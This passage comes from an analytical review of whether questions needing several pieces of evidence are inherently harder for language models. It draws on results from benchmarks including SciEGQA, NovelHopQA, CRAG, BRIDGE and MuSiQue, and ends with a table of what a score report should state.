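The gap in score between questions that need evidence from one region and those that need it from several pages almost disappears when the model is given images of the regions, but it is 27 points when the same model answers the same questions from extracted text.

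Text extraction loses much of what figures and tables show, so a question that needs several regions is more likely to be missing something essential. If the text keeps what is needed from one region 71% of the time, it will keep what is needed from both of two regions about half the time (0.71² = 0.50). The scores of 60% and 44% are on either side of 50%. A large gap can therefore appear even if the model has no particular trouble combining what it reads.

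The fact that the gap nearly disappeared is weaker evidence, because an experiment with 100 questions in each group could easily miss a true gap of seven points. The scoring may also have been more lenient, since a single judge graded this experiment, while five judges voted on the full benchmark. The same model scored 90.3% here with images of the regions and 77.0% on the full benchmark, a difference too large to be due to chance.

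### Length, arithmetic and obscure facts

Longer text is the easiest of these explanations to test. *NovelHopQA* (2025) asks questions of one to four hops about long stretches of fiction, and varies the amount of text separately. With 64,000 tokens of text, the average accuracy of seven models fell by about 12 points from one hop to four. Doubling the text to 128,000 tokens lowered most models' accuracy on one-hop questions by only four to six points. Length matters, but it can't explain the whole drop, and the experts in *LongBench v2* did worse on the shorter texts than on the longer ones.

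A drop of 12 points doesn't show that joining the steps is hard, though, because ordinary mistakes add up over several steps. If a model got 90% of single steps right, independent errors alone would lower its accuracy to about 66% on four-step questions. That drop of 24 points is twice the average drop in *NovelHopQA*.

Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, found evidence of both ordinary mistakes on single steps and a separate problem with joining steps. They trained three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model on single-step questions from MuSiQue. Each model then answered two-step questions one part at a time, putting its first answer into the second part. Even with the passages, the smallest model got the final answer right only 45% of the time, and the largest only 65%. Much of the difficulty was therefore in the single steps.

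The researchers then used these answers, without correcting them, to train each model to answer the whole question directly. All three models improved, even on four-step questions before the training included any. When the models trained on their own direct answers to the same questions, they made little progress. The facts were available in both cases, so the models must have learned something about handling a question with several steps. This result and GPT-4's compositionality gap on CofCA both support the idea that such questions have a distinct difficulty.

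Arithmetic is harder to exclude because few benchmarks report calculation separately from the number of pieces. DROP shows that a question can require a calculation whether its facts are in one sentence or several. Xiang, Han and Ding (2026) built *BRIDGE*, a set of 11,857 questions about scientific papers, and had a language model grade the answers from 0 to 5. ChatGPT-5 scored 4.77 on questions about causes and 3.69 on comparisons, most of which involved numbers. It scored 4.63 when the main evidence was text and 4.10 when it was a table. Nearly all of these questions need at least two steps, so needing more than one step does not explain the differences. If a benchmark's multi-evidence questions contain more comparisons and tables than its other questions do, models will score lower on them for that reason alone.

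How obscure a subject is also has a large effect on scores. On CRAG, GPT-4 Turbo without a search tool scored 21% on questions about popular subjects, 11% on moderately popular ones and 8% on obscure ones. This score subtracts a point for each wrong answer and gives zero for declining to answer, so it is lower than ordinary accuracy.

*Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) describes a program that flags each hop for which the retrieved text seems to lack the needed fact. Accuracy was 68.7% on questions with no flags and 8.5% on questions with four. Only questions with at least four hops can get four flags, so hop count must contribute to that difference. But accuracy also fell with each flag on HotpotQA, whose questions supposedly all have two hops. Searching again for the missing facts raised accuracy by 17.0 points on questions with four flags and by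 0.4 points on questions with none.

Several facts can be hard to find even when a system knows what kind of item to look for. The best system in *ReGround* (Basch, Qu and Gurevych, 2026) was told whether each needed piece was a paragraph, a section, a figure or a table, but its top ten results contained only about 62% of the pieces. There is thus good evidence that length doesn't fully explain why these questions are hard, but much weaker evidence that arithmetic and missing facts don't.

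### Does the label predict what new models get wrong?

HotpotQA labelled a question "hard" if a 2018 model had failed to answer it. By early 2025, the best models answered nearly all of the sound questions with that label. The questions were still classified as the same kind, though they were mostly no longer difficult for these models.

CRAG compares systems of about the same date. Yang and colleagues first tested simple systems that added search results to a language model's prompt. These did especially badly on questions that ask for a list, need further processing of what was found, or contain a false assumption. The researchers then tested five commercial products, including Copilot Pro and ChatGPT Plus. The products did much better on lists and false assumptions, but were weak on counting and similar questions, multi-hop questions, and those that need further processing.

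In CRAG, multi-hop questions were a notable weakness of only one of the two groups of systems, while both groups did badly on facts that change quickly and on less popular subjects. Those two labels therefore predicted failure across systems more reliably than the multi-hop label did.

A label could still predict failures within one generation of models, and hop count often does for small models. Close analysis of larger models' written reasoning shows that the effect is less regular for them.

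### Errors in the reasoning of six models

Yadav and colleagues sorted 1,080 answers to questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue into seven categories, counting each distinct document a model used as a hop. Two categories are for answers that used the right number of documents, with either every step correct or some wrong. Two are for answers that used too few, with the remaining steps either all correct or partly wrong. Two are for answers that used too many, with the irrelevant steps either after the needed ones or before and among them. The seventh is for answers where the model misread the question.

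Using too many documents was the most persistent failure. Irrelevant steps did more harm near the start than at the end, when the model had already found what it needed. The annotators separately marked "overthinking", which means giving needless detail or repeating the same reasoning without progress. Depending on the model, they found it in 37% to 62% of answers on MuSiQue and 12% to 41% on HotpotQA. Many of these models therefore had trouble ignoring irrelevant text or stopping at the right point, as well as combining the right facts.

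For a small 8-billion-parameter model, the share of answers with fully correct reasoning fell from 53% at two hops to 16% at three and 9% at four. The share varied much less for a 70-billion-parameter model of the same family. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also did well up to three hops, but 45% of its answers to four-hop questions included irrelevant steps before or among the needed ones. For one small Qwen model, the figure was 73%.

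The four-hop figures may rest on only about eleven questions, since 9%, 45% and 73% match one, five and eight out of eleven. They also seem to come from MuSiQue alone. On 2WikiMultiHopQA's bridge-comparison questions, which need four articles, every model's reasoning was fully correct 94% to 100% of the time.

The same small model followed nearly all the steps in one kind of four-document question but almost none in another. The inference questions, which don't mention the intermediate step, were hard for every model, though many need only two articles. The best two models reasoned fully correctly on only 50% to 55% of them.

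### Hop count, number of sources or structure

Results from other benchmarks are also evidence against using hop count as a general measure of difficulty. In BRIDGE, ChatGPT-5 scored 4.43 on two-hop questions and 4.42 on questions with three or more hops. It scored only 3.69 on one-hop questions, but there were just 212 of these in a benchmark meant to have none, so they are probably unusual or faulty. In *CrossModalQA* (2026), which combines text and pictures, scores were lower on three-hop questions than on two-hop or four-hop ones, probably because its hardest type, questions about sets of images, usually takes three hops.

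Where scores do fall steadily as hop count rises, other sources of difficulty may be rising too. In CRiT-QA, for example, Yun and colleagues deliberately added one false chain for each hop. *GRADE* (2025) avoids this problem by rating hop count and search difficulty (how hard the evidence is to find) on separate scales, then testing how search difficulty affects accuracy among questions with the same number of hops.

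Questions that need more pieces of evidence are harder mainly when a system has to find the evidence itself. In SciEGQA, scores were 3.3 points lower on questions that needed several regions of a page than on questions that needed one when the input was the whole paper, but almost the same when the input was only the evidence. The distance between pieces of evidence may matter as much as their number. ChatGPT-5's score in BRIDGE fell from 4.69 when all the evidence was on the first two pages to 3.88 when some of it was on pages 11 to 20.

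A question's structure affects difficulty most clearly when a system has to search for evidence or answer from memory. Questions that require a chain of lookups, each depending on the one before, were much harder than questions with parallel lookups. This was true for the 2018 HotpotQA baseline when it had to search, and in Greenblatt's tests of recall.

The order of difficulty can reverse when models are given the text. Comparison questions, which are usually parallel, were the hardest type in BRIDGE, where they often involved numbers in distant tables. In 2WikiMultiHopQA, questions that combine two chains with a comparison were the easiest for models to follow.

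Even a measure designed for the purpose poorly predicts the difficulty of individual questions. Samadi and Rafiei estimated how hard the evidence would be to find from a question's structure and the rarity of the names in it. Their estimates had correlations of 0.23 and 0.29 with the results of two search systems for bridge questions, and 0.05 and 0.11 for comparison questions, where 1 would be perfect. The same questions were easy for one system, which typically ranked both needed documents near the top, and fairly hard for the other, which placed the second document at an average rank of 4.5.

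A question's structure is the most useful measure of its difficulty when a system has to search for or recall the evidence, because it indicates whether the second lookup depends on the first. When the text is supplied, the kind of evidence and the question's wording seem to matter at least as much as the number of hops.

### The case for calling it a kind of question

The opposing view is that "needs several pieces of evidence" describes how a question relates to the available text, and that difficulty should be measured afterwards for a particular model. The definition supports this view because it doesn't mention difficulty. *LongBench Pro* (2026) applies this separation by labeling tasks independently for how much of the text they require, how long the text is and how difficult they are.

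Difficulty also varies too much with the model and the input format for these questions to form a fixed class. REALHOP's changes made MuSiQue questions far harder for GPT-4o but only slightly harder for Gemini 3.6 Flash. In SciEGQA, converting images to text widened a gap from two points to 27.

Defenders of a difficulty class can fairly reply that a group may be harder on average and still include easy questions, and that the training results of Shin and colleagues are evidence that models can lack the skill of joining steps. But these points support only the narrower claim that some models find it hard to use one fact to reach another, and that some multi-evidence questions require this. Many others don't, either because their facts are independent or because the text offers a shortcut.

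The evidence therefore fits better with the view that difficulty depends on the kind of question than with the view that it depends on where the facts are. A direct test of the second view would keep the question and its facts the same and change only where the facts are, for example by putting them on one page or on two. SciEGQA, LongBench and CRAG all compare different questions instead.

### What a report should state with the score

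A score on these questions is interpretable only if readers know what the model received and how the designers established that it needed several pieces. SciEGQA's multi-page questions show what such a report could include, and what is missing even from a careful benchmark:

| What to state | SciEGQA's multi-page questions |
|---|---|
| The evidence unit | A region, such as a paragraph or a table with its notes, with regions on at least two pages |
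| How the designers checked that every piece was needed | An expert's judgement, without a test that removed one piece |
| What the model received | The whole paper (29.1%), the pages with evidence (64.7%) or only the regions (69.7%) |
| The score on single-evidence questions in the same setting | 40.5%, 71.0% and 76.9%, on different and unmatched questions |
| The score without any text, and with one piece missing | No result |
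| Results by structure and number of steps | No result |
| The number of questions and the margin of error | 318, with a margin of about five points either way |
| The scoring method | A majority of five language-model judges, which agreed with people on 92% of 200 answers |

Researchers could test the same models without the text and with one piece of evidence removed, which would supply the missing scores. They could reuse the existing questions and leave out the regions that the experts have already marked.
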